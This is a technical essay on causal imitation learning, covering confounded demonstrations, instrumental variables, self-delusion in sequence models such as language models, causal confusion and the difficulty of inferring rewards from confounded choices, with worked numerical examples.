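Suppose the light is on half the time and the road is wet half the time, independently. The driver brakes whenever the light is on. Braking succeeds on a dry road and keeping speed succeeds on a wet one, so the driver succeeds half the time. A clone that ignores the neighbour brakes at random and also succeeds half the time.

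Now suppose the neighbour brakes whenever the light is on or the road is wet, and the clone takes this into account. In the quarter of cases where the neighbour keeps going, the clone never brakes, which is always wrong because the road is dry. When the neighbour brakes, the clone brakes with probability 2/3 and the road is wet with probability 2/3, independently, so the clone succeeds 4/9 of the time. Its overall success rate is 3/4 × 4/9 = 33%. The driver succeeds in 2/3 of the cases where the neighbour brakes, because if the light is off the road must be wet, and the driver correctly keeps going, but the clone can't tell which of these cases it is in.

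Knowing whether the neighbour is braking raises the accuracy of predicting the driver's action from 50% to 75%, so an engineer who chose inputs by predictive accuracy would include the neighbour's braking. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the clone's distribution of outcomes differed from the expert's by 0.0018 without braking as an input and by 0.2937 with it, where 0 means identical.

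With 20 observed variables, there are over a million possible sets to test. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* proves that it is enough to test the set of all variables available to the learner that directly or indirectly affect the action or the outcome. If that set doesn't qualify, no other set does. In the horn example, this set includes the side view and excludes the neighbour's braking, which affects neither the driver's action nor the outcome.

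### Several actions in a row

Copying a sequence of actions is harder because an early action can carry hidden information that a later one relies on. In another example from Kumor and colleagues, U1 and U2 are hidden fair coins. The expert's first action equals U1. A signal then appears that equals U1 XOR U2, and the expert's second action equals the signal. The outcome is good if the first action XOR the second equals U2, so the expert always succeeds because U1 cancels out. The learner can't see U1 when it takes its first action, so that action matches U1, and the learner succeeds, only half of the time.

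Kumor and colleagues test the actions in reverse order. They start with the last action, replace the expert's way of choosing it with the learner's, redraw the graph accordingly, and move to the action before. Each action has to meet one of two requirements:

- the variables the learner uses for it satisfy the imitation backdoor condition in the redrawn graph;
- the action no longer affects the outcome, given what the learner will do later.

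The second requirement allows a later action to make up for an earlier mistake. For example, a learner may be unable to copy how an expert chose a lane, but this does no harm if its next action always puts the car in the correct lane.

These examples are designed so that the wrong inputs hurt performance as much as possible. In their 2026 monograph, Bareinboim and colleagues also tested randomly generated models. The average gap in performance was at most 0.05% when they used the condition to choose the inputs, and at most 0.27% when they used either all the observed variables or only those that directly affect the expert's action. Even for a graph where no guarantee is possible, the average gap was only 0.19%. So when the condition fails, copying could go badly wrong, but it often won't.

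### Matching results instead of behaviour

When the graph rules out a general guarantee, the data can sometimes still identify a policy that matches the expert. The action must affect the unrecorded outcome only through a recorded result, S. If nothing hidden affects both S and the outcome, a learner that makes S good as often as the expert does will also match the expert on the outcome.

In a numerical example adapted from Zhang and colleagues, the action affects S only through a recorded intermediate step, and a hidden cause affects both the action and S. A learner can calculate from the records that S would be good 82% of the time if everyone took action 0 and 18% of the time if everyone took action 1. The expert takes action 0 82% of the time, and S is good 82% of the time. If a clone takes action 0 just as often, S is good only 0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 70% of the time. A learner that always takes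 action 0 matches the expert's 82% even though it behaves differently.

### What can be guaranteed without a graph

People often don't know the causal graph in enough detail to use these tests. In *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ask what a learner can guarantee when hidden causes might affect everything. They use partial identification, which means calculating the range of values that fit the data when the data don't determine a single value.

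Suppose that outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and a share P(x) of demonstrators choose action x. Their average outcome is E[Y | x]. The others might get anything from 0 to 1 from the same action, so the interventional reward is between

E[Y | x] · P(x) and E[Y | x] · P(x) + 1 − P(x).

Even when every win is recorded, the floor data from the mirrored casino show only that M1 and M2 would each pay between 22.5% (0.45 × 0.5) and 72.5% of the time under random assignment. A learner that doesn't know the players' inclinations can therefore be sure of winning only 22.5% of the time, half as often as the players do.

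Ruan and colleagues prove that this problem is general. In the worst case, an action works only for people who would have chosen it anyway. A policy π that can't see the hidden cause then earns

sum over x of π(x) · P(x) · E[Y | x],

which is less than the demonstrators' average, the same sum without π(x). The result extends to sequences of actions. Ruan and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments with hidden causes, and most imitators did worse than their experts.

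If the hidden causes affect only the rewards, or only what happens next, the learner can search for the policy that minimizes the most by which the expert could outperform it in any environment that fits the data and assumptions. If this worst-case gap is zero or less, the policy does at least as well as the expert in every such environment. Such a policy may not exist. The argument above rules it out for a single decision with a confounded reward, but in a longer task the learner may be able to spend more time in states where the expert does well.

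Ruan and colleagues tested one version on simulated driving, where the expert knows about slippery roads, and another on treatment decisions based on intensive-care records. Both achieved higher reward than cloning and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a classifier can't distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. These methods don't need a detailed graph, but they assume that the recorded state captures everything from the past that matters and that the hidden causes are drawn anew at each step.

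### Instruments and unseen noise

Some disturbances are hidden from the expert too, like the gust that turns the cyclist's handlebars. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, adds the case of shared control, where a computer's assistance can make the executed action differ from the one the user intended. In both cases, the learner has to estimate the intended action from records of the executed one.

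Economists often deal with hidden causes by using an instrument, such as bed occupancy in the intensive-care study. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* explains the idea with airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise in the holiday season, so someone looking at sales records might conclude that charging more attracts customers. Fuel costs also change ticket prices, but they are unrelated to how many people want to fly and affect sales only through the price. If tickets cost $20 more on average when fuel is expensive, and the airline sells 10 fewer seats per flight, then it sells half a seat fewer per flight for each extra dollar it charges.

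The fuel cost is the instrument here. An instrument must change the cause being studied, be unrelated to the hidden confounder, and affect the result only through that cause.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, applied this idea to imitation by using the past as the instrument. Suppose that a pilot always steers back by half of the drone's distance from its course, and that a gust both moves the drone and turns it:

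current distance: s = h + w,
recorded steering: a = −0.5 · s + w.

Here h is the distance a few seconds earlier and w is the effect of the gust, which averages zero, is independent of h and has the same variance as h. In the records, the pilot's corrections and the gusts cancel out, so s and a are uncorrelated. A clone that fits a straight line to s and a would learn never to correct the course.

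The earlier distance h solves this problem because it is unrelated to the gust. When h is one metre larger, s is one metre larger on average and a is 0.5 lower. Dividing the change in a by the change in s gives −0.5, which is the pilot's rule.

Swamy and colleagues proposed two algorithms based on this. DoubIL uses a simulator to generate new states without the original noise. ResiduIL needs only the recordings, and trains the policy against a second network that is trained to predict the policy's errors from the past.

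### Separating what the expert saw from the noise

An expert may have information that the learner lacks, while unseen noise also disturbs the recorded actions. Shao and colleagues address both problems with a method called DML-IL. They assume that the noise adds to the intended action, averages zero, and is independent of the noise k steps earlier.

1. **Set a target.** The learner can't see everything the expert saw, but the history of states and actions may reveal some of it. Past ticket prices, for instance, give clues about seasonal demand. The target policy π_h(h_t) is the average action the expert would intend given the history h_t.
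2. **Use older history as the instrument.** The history up to k steps ago, h_{t−k}, helps predict the current situation but is unrelated to the current noise.
3. **Write down the restriction.** For every possible older history, the difference between the recorded action a_t and the target policy's action must average zero:

   E[a_t − π_h(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0.

4. **Model the intervening steps.** Train a model to predict the latest k steps and the next action from the older history.
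5. **Fit the policy.** Generate histories and actions from this model, and train a neural network to choose actions for the generated histories that are as close as possible to the generated actions.

The equation in step 3 is a conditional moment restriction. It holds because the recorded action is the intended action plus noise, and the noise averages to zero whatever the older history was. Predicting a_t from the full history would fail because the latest states and actions are correlated with the current noise. Once deployed, the learner also adds its own actions to the history, and treating them as evidence of what an expert saw is a separate source of error.

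Shao and colleagues prove that, over a task of T steps, the imitation gap is at most

T² · (c · ε · ν + 2δ).

ε measures how far the learned policy is from satisfying the restriction. The factor ν measures how large the policy's error can be when ε is small, and it grows with k because older history is a weaker instrument. The constant c depends on the shape of the noise, and δ measures how much of the expert's extra information the history does not reveal.

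More data can reduce ε but not δ. In the mirrored casino, every play brings a new player and a new pattern of lights, and past plays give no information about the current ones, so no instrument would raise the cloner's win rate above 30%.

The bound is also loose for long tasks. If each of 500 steps has a reward between 0 and 1, the gap can't exceed 500 whatever δ is, and a δ of only 0.001 makes the bound 2 × 0.001 × 500² = 500.

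In the experiments, each learner received 40 simulated demonstrations of 500 steps. One task was to set ticket prices. In the others, simulated robots called Ant, Half Cheetah and Hopper had to move at a changing target speed that only the expert knew, while noise such as wind disturbed them. DML-IL got the highest reward in all four tasks. Cloning did little better than acting at random, even when it used the history. ResiduIL scored between the two because it removes the noise but doesn't use the history to infer what the expert knew.

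When the noise lasted 20 steps, DML-IL did little better than ResiduIL at setting prices, because demand 20 steps earlier is a poor predictor of current demand. Shao and colleagues warn that DML-IL doesn't suit every field, especially healthcare, where confounders' effects on actions often aren't additive. The user also has to know k, or at least an upper bound on it.

### Checking the instrument

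Choosing k too small makes the instrument invalid. Zeng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, show that methods designed for noise that affects two consecutive actions perform much worse when it affects three. They propose a way to find out from the demonstrations which past states are valid instruments:

1. Pick a past state as the candidate.
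2. Use it as an instrument to estimate the expert's policy.
3. Subtract the estimated policy's actions from the recorded ones.
4. Test whether the remainder is independent of the candidate. If it isn't, try an older state.

If the candidate is a valid instrument, only noise unrelated to it should remain. An invalid candidate usually leaves a remainder that depends on it, but not when every relationship is linear and all the noise follows a normal distribution. Every candidate would pass the test in that case, because step 2 makes the remainder uncorrelated with the candidate, and uncorrelated variables are then always independent.

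With enough demonstrations in three simulated environments, Zeng and colleagues identified a valid instrument more than 80% of the time, and about 90% of the time in the two robot tasks. With few demonstrations, the test may miss a dependence and accept a state that is too recent. Policies trained with the chosen instrument beat cloning and both algorithms from Swamy and colleagues. They also beat them in environments without confounding, most clearly when demonstrations were scarce, so some of their advantage may not come from removing confounding.

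### Longer tasks

Even with the right inputs, a clone makes small errors. Over a long task, these can lead it into situations that no demonstration covers, where it makes larger errors. Tagor and colleagues studied this with a simulated ant-like robot navigating a maze in the wind. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the learner has only a compass whose reading depends on both the robot's direction and the wind.

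Like the neighbour's braking, the compass reading helps predict the expert's actions but is a bad input. During training, a learner may find that the expert turns right when the compass points east, without detecting that an eastward gust caused both. When the wind changes, the learner steers into walls. The backdoor condition excludes the compass, but it can't guarantee an exact match here because the body's direction stays hidden.

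Applying the sequential test to a thousand steps would be impractical, so Tagor and colleagues apply it to a short stretch and reuse the result throughout the task. This is valid if hidden influences last no more than k steps and every step has the same causal structure. In the large ant maze, windows of 1 to 10 steps worked best, and most methods did much worse with no history or with 100 steps.

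Combining the selected inputs with two existing learning methods gives Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn. Causal SQIL assigns a reward of 1 to each step in the demonstrations and 0 to each step the learner takes, then trains a policy to maximise the total reward. Causal IQ-Learn estimates the long-run value of each action in a way that implies a reward function consistent with the expert's behaviour. Both let the learner practise in the environment, so it can learn to return to situations like those in the demonstrations after a mistake.

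In the other two mazes, tremors disturb a humanoid robot. The table gives success rates when the wind or tremors differed from those in the demonstrations. The last column shows the best of four methods that used every available input.

| Maze | Expert | Causal cloning | Causal GAIL | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Best with all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6% | 77.9% | 74.1% | 90.7% | 84.3% | 0.0% |
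| Ant, large | 55.9% | 39.8% | 7.3% | 45.0% | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8% | 10.4% | 0.0% | 24.7% | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |

Choosing the right inputs made the largest difference in the ant mazes, where every method that used the compass failed completely. Practice mattered more as the tasks got longer, but the comparison isn't equal because cloning involved no practice. In the large humanoid maze, the differences between the expert, both forms of cloning and Causal SQIL are small enough to be due to chance.

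When the wind followed the same pattern as in the demonstrations, the methods that used every input performed about as well as the causal versions, and sometimes better. Testing them only under those conditions would not have revealed the failure.

### How a learner can surpass the expert

Causal SQIL beat the expert in the medium ant maze by 3.1 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1 point on each figure. The other leads over the expert in the table could easily be due to chance. Tagor and colleagues don't isolate the reason for the lead. But the expert was a trained policy that failed about one attempt in eight, and a learner that practises may recover from some mistakes the expert didn't.

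A learner can also do better than the demonstrator by failing to copy a harmful habit, as the cloner does in the greedy casino. But the learner can't tell from demonstrations without outcomes whether a habit is harmful.

A learner can outperform the demonstrator more reliably if it knows something about the reward. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a driver takes action 1 90% of the time and action 0 otherwise, because of operating errors. Action 1 earns α and action 0 earns nothing, but the learner doesn't know α. Copying the driver earns 0.9α on average, the same as the driver. If the learner knows that α is positive, it can always take action 1 and earn α. If α might be negative, always taking action 1 could do worse than the driver, while copying would still match the driver's reward.

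## When a learner treats its own actions as evidence

In the mirrored casino, a player's choice to head for M1 reveals that M1 is the better machine, because the drinks and the lights influenced that choice. When a cloner that saw neither the drinks nor the lights picks M1, its choice doesn't reveal which machine is better.

A causal graph shows what has changed. While a person is choosing, the hidden cause U affects both the action X and the outcome Y:

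X ← U → Y, and X → Y.

When an imitator takes over, its recorded inputs H and some random numbers determine the action, so the arrow from U to X disappears:

H → X → Y, and U → Y.

H may itself depend on U, for instance when past results hint at the hidden cause. The imitator's action can then be correlated with U, but anyone who already knows H learns nothing more about U from the action:

P(U | H, X) = P(U | H).

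This equation generally fails for a person who can see U, which is why the person's intended action is worth recording. A learner that applies the person's graph to itself will draw false conclusions from its own actions.

### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this error with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one.

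Let θ be the number of the box with the prize. Anyone who watches the expert open box 1 can apply Bayes' rule:

P(θ = 1 | expert opens 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

Now a sequence model, which learns to predict the next item in a series, trains on records of the box opened and what was inside. The records leave out θ. When the model takes the expert's place, it opens each box half the time, wherever the prize is, so the correct calculation is

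P(θ = 1 | model opens 1) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½.

In every training record, however, a prize follows the opening of a box. The model therefore predicts a prize with probability 1 whichever box it opens. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The model has learned the data perfectly, since its prediction is right whenever the expert chooses, and more records of the expert would only confirm that prediction.

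In causal notation, the model uses P(θ | X) where it should use P(θ | do(X)), which here equals P(θ) because the prize is placed before the player picks a box. If somebody instead put the prize in whichever box the player had picked, the model would be right to expect it there.

### How a loss can raise confidence

The error can grow when the learner acts repeatedly. Ortega and colleagues simulate five slot machines. The best pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%.

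Seeing the expert play a machine multiplies the odds that this machine is the best, relative to any one other machine, by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. A win multiplies those odds by 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, and a loss divides them by 3.

Suppose a model trained on the expert's records plays machine 3 and loses. The probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. But if the model treats its own choice as the expert's, the choice multiplies the odds by 6 and the loss divides them by 3, so the odds double and the probability rises to 33%. After ten straight losses on machine 3, the probability would be more than 99%.

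Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 plays for each kind of learner. The learner that counted its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of its three runs, and in one of those it played that machine 19 times out of 20. The learner that didn't count its own choices ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three runs.

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ran a similar bandit for 2,000 plays, varying how often the expert erred and how often the feedback was wrong. Small changes to either rate could make the deluded learner fail badly instead of matching the expert. In the worst case, it repeated its first choice on every later play, so it was right in only a fifth of the runs.

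The switch is abrupt because, once a learner is nearly certain of a wrong machine, new evidence on average either strengthens or weakens the mistake. In this bandit, it strengthens the mistake if the expert's choices are more informative than the feedback. Here the choices have a factor of 6 and the feedback has a factor of 3, so the learner can get stuck permanently. If the feedback were wrong less than one time in seven, instead of one in four, its factor would exceed 6 and the learner would eventually recover. A clumsier expert also helps, as Swamy and colleagues observed, because the learner then treats each choice as weaker evidence.

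### Hidden causes behind text

Language models are sequence models trained mostly on text by people who knew things they didn't write down. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that has to say who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the training text, a writer who named an author usually knew who it was, so after making the guess, the model is more likely to treat Maxwell as the author in the rest of its answer.

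The hidden cause can also be the skill of whoever is acting. In another example from Douglas and colleagues, a player lays down three cards, each a heart or a diamond. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. A model learns from players who choose at random and then has to play as the winners did.

A quarter of the random players who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart. A third of the winners therefore started with a diamond, so the model starts with one a third of the time. After a diamond, it always plays two more, because every winner who started that way did. The model's first move thus reflects the random players' chances of winning after a diamond, even though the model itself is certain to win from there.

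Retraining the model on its own winning games fixes this. The share of games it starts with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5, and approaches 1.

### Leaving out the learner's own choices

The most direct remedy is to change the calculation. With a_t for the learner's past actions and o_t for their results, the deluded learner computes

P(θ | history) ∝ P(θ) × product over t of P(a_t | θ) · P(o_t | θ, a_t).

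The correct version treats each past action as an intervention and drops the first factor:

P(θ | history) ∝ P(θ) × product over t of P(o_t | θ, a_t).

The learner then draws a value of θ from this distribution and acts as the expert would if that value were true, which is a form of Thompson sampling. Ortega and colleagues compare it with the hypothesis that the brain sends a copy of each movement command to the senses. The copy would keep the brain from mistaking the body's own movements for outside events, which could be why people can't tickle themselves.

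The calculation requires a model that represents θ and separates the two factors, and demonstrations alone generally can't provide one. If the learner opens box 2 where the recorded expert opened box 1, the record doesn't show what was in box 2. Another record in which the expert opened box 2 doesn't help, because the prize was in a different place that day. The instruments in the previous section address a different problem, noise that the expert couldn't see.

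### Asking the expert during training

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method called counterfactual teaching. The learner acts, and at each step an expert who knows θ says what they would have done. The learner is trained to predict the expert's answer but continues from its own action. Because the learner chose its earlier actions without knowing θ, those actions provide no information about θ in the training data, so the network learns not to treat them as evidence.

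The procedure closely resembles DAgger, an older algorithm designed for cloned policies that drift into situations the demonstrations don't cover. Swamy and colleagues tested DAgger on a simulated running robot whose target speed only the expert knew. The learner could see only whether it was too fast or too slow. Giving a cloned policy the last five steps as extra input made it perform worse. With DAgger, performance did not drop sharply, and the learner eventually predicted the expert's actions better.

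They also prove that learners trained on the consequences of their own actions can match the expert's average reward over a long enough task. This requires that the history eventually reveals the hidden state, early mistakes are recoverable, and training succeeds in matching the expert. Cloning has no such guarantee, because an early mistake can mislead the learner for the rest of the task.

The difficulty is that an expert has to be available, and nobody wants to put a human driver into every dangerous situation that a half-trained car might reach. For language models, a larger model can serve as the expert. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model supervises text that the student has written. *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) notes that this method has become increasingly common, but that in long interactions the student may reach states where the teacher's guidance is unreliable.

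Asking the expert also doesn't give the learner what the expert knows. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a teacher that could see reference answers reached a correct answer 77% of the time when continuing from a small model's failed attempts, compared with 37% for the student. At best, the student can match the average of what the teacher would write across all the reference answers the teacher might have seen. In the example with the two boxes, that average is 50:50, so the student would be rightly unsure and still find the frog half the time.

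### Learning from how the world responds

Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, do without the expert's help, but let the learner practise in the environment. Their example of the error is a car that concludes from its own speed that there can't be ice on the road. The method works as follows:

1. Let the learner explore without access to the hidden state.
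2. Train a network to infer the hidden state from how the environment responds. The exploring learner's actions can't give the state away, so the network has to rely on the responses.
3. Use this network to estimate the hidden state in each expert demonstration.
4. Train a policy to copy the expert, given the estimated state.
5. In use, update the estimate after every step and act on it.

In the five-machine bandit, the result closely matched the correct calculation. Vuorio and colleagues then tried three control tasks. In one, a spacecraft had to land even though its left and right engine controls might be swapped. In the other two, one robot had to reach a target speed and another a target location, and only the expert could see the target exactly. The method clearly beat cloning in all three tasks, matched DAgger in two and came close in the third.

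GAIL also practises in the environment, and such methods can solve the problem in theory. In these tests, it did better than cloning with the spacecraft but worse than cloning with both robots.

The approach assumes that the hidden state stays the same throughout a task, which gives the learner time to infer it. It would not help in the mirrored casino, where the hidden state changes with every play.

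A simpler remedy is to train the model further on records of its own behaviour, including the failures. Douglas and colleagues tested this with a padlock that has 15 switches. Ten settings are the same in every game, and five change. The experts in the data know the whole code, so a small model trained on their games predicted that its own guesses would open the lock. Further training cut the measured gap between its predictions and the truth from 1.39 to 0.18. The model found the right code only slightly more often, in 17.1% of cases instead of 16.3%, so the training mostly taught it to predict that its guesses could fail.

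### Evidence from language-model agents

Experiments since 2025 have found behaviour that resembles self-delusion. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models the history of a ten-armed bandit. A random policy had chosen the actions, so an action's frequency did not indicate its value. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, still chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, though it stuck too readily to the best action it had already tried. Schmied and colleagues attribute the smaller model's behaviour to training on recorded text, and found that reinforcement learning made the models explore more.

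Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied six small models that call software tools. When the transcript included a failed call and its error message, the probability that a model would choose that call again from four candidates rose from 6% to 54%. The models showed 83% of this increase even when the message didn't indicate whether the call had worked. Gumaan concludes that the models copy text in their context. A deluded learner would behave similarly because it treats its own choice as evidence that the choice was good, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Replacing the failed call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

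In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total by looking up numbers in a list. When the researchers planted mistakes in a model's earlier answers, it made more mistakes later, even if it had over 200 billion parameters. The models could see everything they needed for the task, but they may have taken the earlier mistakes as evidence of a careless writer. Sinha and colleagues describe the change as a drift towards "a personality that makes errors". Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show the effect, even when all their earlier answers were wrong.

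None of these experiments isolates self-delusion. A direct test would compare how a model responds to its own earlier action with how it responds to the same action by someone who knew the hidden state. A deluded model would respond the same way in both cases, when it should respond differently.

### Causal confusion

A cloner can also go wrong when nothing is hidden. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example in which a camera films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The cloner learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded driver's actions very well, but on the road it doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after the car has started braking.

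The recording includes the driver's real reason, the pedestrian, but the cloner has relied on a by-product of the action instead. Covering the dashboard solves the problem. In the two-box example, the expert's reason is missing from the data, so no choice of inputs can recover it.

The two errors can look alike because the misleading by-product is often the learner's own previous action. Drivers who are braking usually keep braking, so a clone can predict them well by repeating the last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving game where adding the car's past positions to the model's input improved predictions of the expert but roughly halved the distance driven and nearly doubled the number of collisions.

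To fix this, they train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then choose the subset by asking an expert about selected situations or by trying the policies and comparing rewards. Later researchers have proposed many fixes for particular cases. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that none has been shown to work in the other cases, and still calls the problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning".

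### The tickle defence

Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether people should treat their own actions as evidence. In a standard example, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory recommends the action a person would be most glad to learn they had taken. Since smokers are more likely to have the lesion, the theory seems to advise against smoking, even though abstaining does not prevent cancer.

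The philosopher Ellery Eells gave the best-known reply, now called the tickle defence, in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982). He argued that the lesion affects the choice only through the person's desires and beliefs. Someone who notices the desire, or "tickle", therefore already has evidence of the lesion, and going on to smoke adds no more.

Suppose that half of all people have the lesion. The urge to smoke affects 80% of people with the lesion and 20% of people without it. The smoking rate is 75% among people who feel the urge and 25% among people who don't feel it. Someone who knows only that a person smokes should put the chance that the person has the lesion at 65%. Someone who has noticed their own urge to smoke should put their chance at 80%, whether or not they smoke.

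The intent-conditioned rule relies on the same separation. If a coin flip sends a player in the greedy casino to M2 when they intended to play M1, their intention still provides all the information about the hidden cause, and the realised action affects only the payout. A self-deluded learner instead treats the action as evidence about the hidden cause, even when no informed inclination led to it.

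David Lewis objected that a theory of decision should also cover people who don't fully know their own motives. The same difficulty would arise in the casino if players named a machine and then made the final choice themselves. Someone who named M1 but walked to M2 might have just noticed the lights, so the switch would also be informative. When the final choice is made by a coin or an algorithm given only the stated intention, a switch provides no such information, even if some players report their intentions wrongly.

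### When an artificial agent's first impulse is informative

An artificial agent can have something like an intended action if one part of it proposes an action and another part decides. The proposal gives the deciding part new information only if it draws on inputs that the deciding part doesn't receive. Otherwise the agent can do without the proposal, just as software can do without a physician's intended choice when that choice depends on nothing hidden from the software.

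Suppose a warehouse robot has a fast controller with a floor sensor and a slower planner that sees only a map. The floor is wet a quarter of the time. The controller starts to brake on 90% of wet floors and 20% of dry ones. When it does, the planner should raise its estimate that the floor is wet from 25% to

(0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75) = 60%.

If the planner also received the sensor's reading, the impulse to brake would give it no additional information. If the controller had no sensor and had only learned to brake as often as human drivers do, the estimate should stay at 25%, even though the same impulse in a human driver would have been a warning.

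A language model that drafts an answer and then reconsiders it usually works from the same text both times. The draft can't add information from outside that text, but it may contain something useful that the final answer would otherwise miss. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* that agents in simple grid worlds often represented the state of the world more reliably than their actions reflected it. An agent's early impulse might preserve some of that information and so help the agent use what it has already seen.

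## Inferring rewards from confounded choices

A cloner can only repeat what people do. A learner that works out what people want could pursue it in situations they never faced, or do so more successfully than they can. To infer wants from choices, it needs a model of how people choose. The usual model allows for mistakes but assumes that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones:

P(a) = exp(β · r(a)) / sum over b of exp(β · r(b)).

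Here r(a) is the reward the person gets from action a, and β measures how reliably they pick the best action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they pick the best action almost every time. Researchers call such a person noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. In tasks with many steps, the total reward expected from an action onwards replaces r(a).

With two actions, we can turn the formula around:

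r(1) − r(2) = ln(P(1) / P(2)) / β.

If people choose action 1 three times as often as action 2, and β is 1, then action 1 is worth ln 3 ≈ 1.10 more to them. Choices reveal only this difference, because adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change how often people choose each action.

The model assumes that every departure from the best action is a random slip. A hidden cause violates this assumption by making the departures systematic. In the clinic example, doctors give treatment 1 to four patients out of five, so a learner that can't see the patients' ages infers that treatment 1 is worth ln 4 ≈ 1.39 more than treatment 0. But giving everyone treatment 0 would cure twice as many people.

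### Equal shares in both casinos

In both casinos, half of the players choose each machine. Since ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0, a learner that sees only these choices infers that the machines are equally rewarding. This is right on average, but on every play one machine is much better than the other. The learner wins 30% of the time whichever machine it picks, the same as the cloner.

If the learner can see the drinks and the lights, it finds that in each of the four situations, every player picks the same machine. The formula then gives an infinite difference in reward, so the learner has to impose some limit. If players picked the other machine by mistake 5% of the time, the difference would be ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.94. Either way, the learner concludes that players strongly favour the machine they pick.

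| | Greedy casino | Mirrored casino |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred from choices alone | Machines equally good | Machines equally good |
| Resulting win rate | 30% | 30% |
| Inferred when drinks and lights are visible | Chosen machine much better | Chosen machine much better |
| Resulting win rate | 15% | 45% |
| Best possible win rate | 45% | 45% |

If players want to win, the second inference is right in the mirrored casino and wrong in the greedy one, where the extra information halves the learner's win rate. More choice data wouldn't help, because the well-informed players and the exploited ones make identical choices.

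A wrong reward can also cause harm in situations where a copied habit would never apply. In either casino, the learner would infer that drunk players value blinking machines. A planner that used this reward to equip a new casino for drunk customers would make every machine blink. This would not help even players from the mirrored casino win, because the light there only happened to mark the machine with better odds.

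### Values and errors

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how general this problem is. It describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The learner sees only the policy π = p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever reward function it is given. So even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour rules out no reward function.

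Three simple explanations fit every policy:

- the person has no preferences and acts from habit;
- the person wants exactly what they do, and always picks the best action;
- the person wants the opposite of what they do, and always picks the worst action.

The greedy and mirrored casinos illustrate the last two. In every row of the payout table, the two machines' win rates add up to 60%, so each payout in the mirrored casino is 60% minus the corresponding payout in the greedy casino. The constant doesn't affect choices, so switching casinos amounts to reversing the sign of the reward. Players who always pick the best machine in the mirrored casino behave exactly like players who always pick the worst one in the greedy casino.

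When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function. Putting a minus sign in front of both adds almost nothing to the program, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. The three explanations above are also close to the shortest possible, because each needs little more than a description of the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic account would be longer, since it has to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate or wine. They support this by pointing out that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has found a simple rule for extracting values from behaviour.

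Whatever policy a learner adopts, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes its regret at least half of the worst regret possible. Suppose a learner sees the drinks and lights but doesn't know which casino it is in. Following the players gives it no regret in the mirrored casino and a regret of 30 percentage points in the greedy one, and opposing them does the reverse. Picking at random gives a regret of 15 points in each, and no other rule has a smaller worst-case regret.

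People nevertheless often agree about what others want and when they are making mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions not learned from observing behaviour, and call these normative assumptions. Noisy rationality is one such assumption, and it amounts to assuming the mirrored casino. Other researchers assume that people make particular errors, such as giving too little weight to the future, and estimate the strength of those errors together with the person's preferences.

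In the greedy casino, sober players give up 40 percentage points by choosing for themselves, while drunk players give up 20, so a learner could be misled by the plausible assumption that sober players are more trustworthy.

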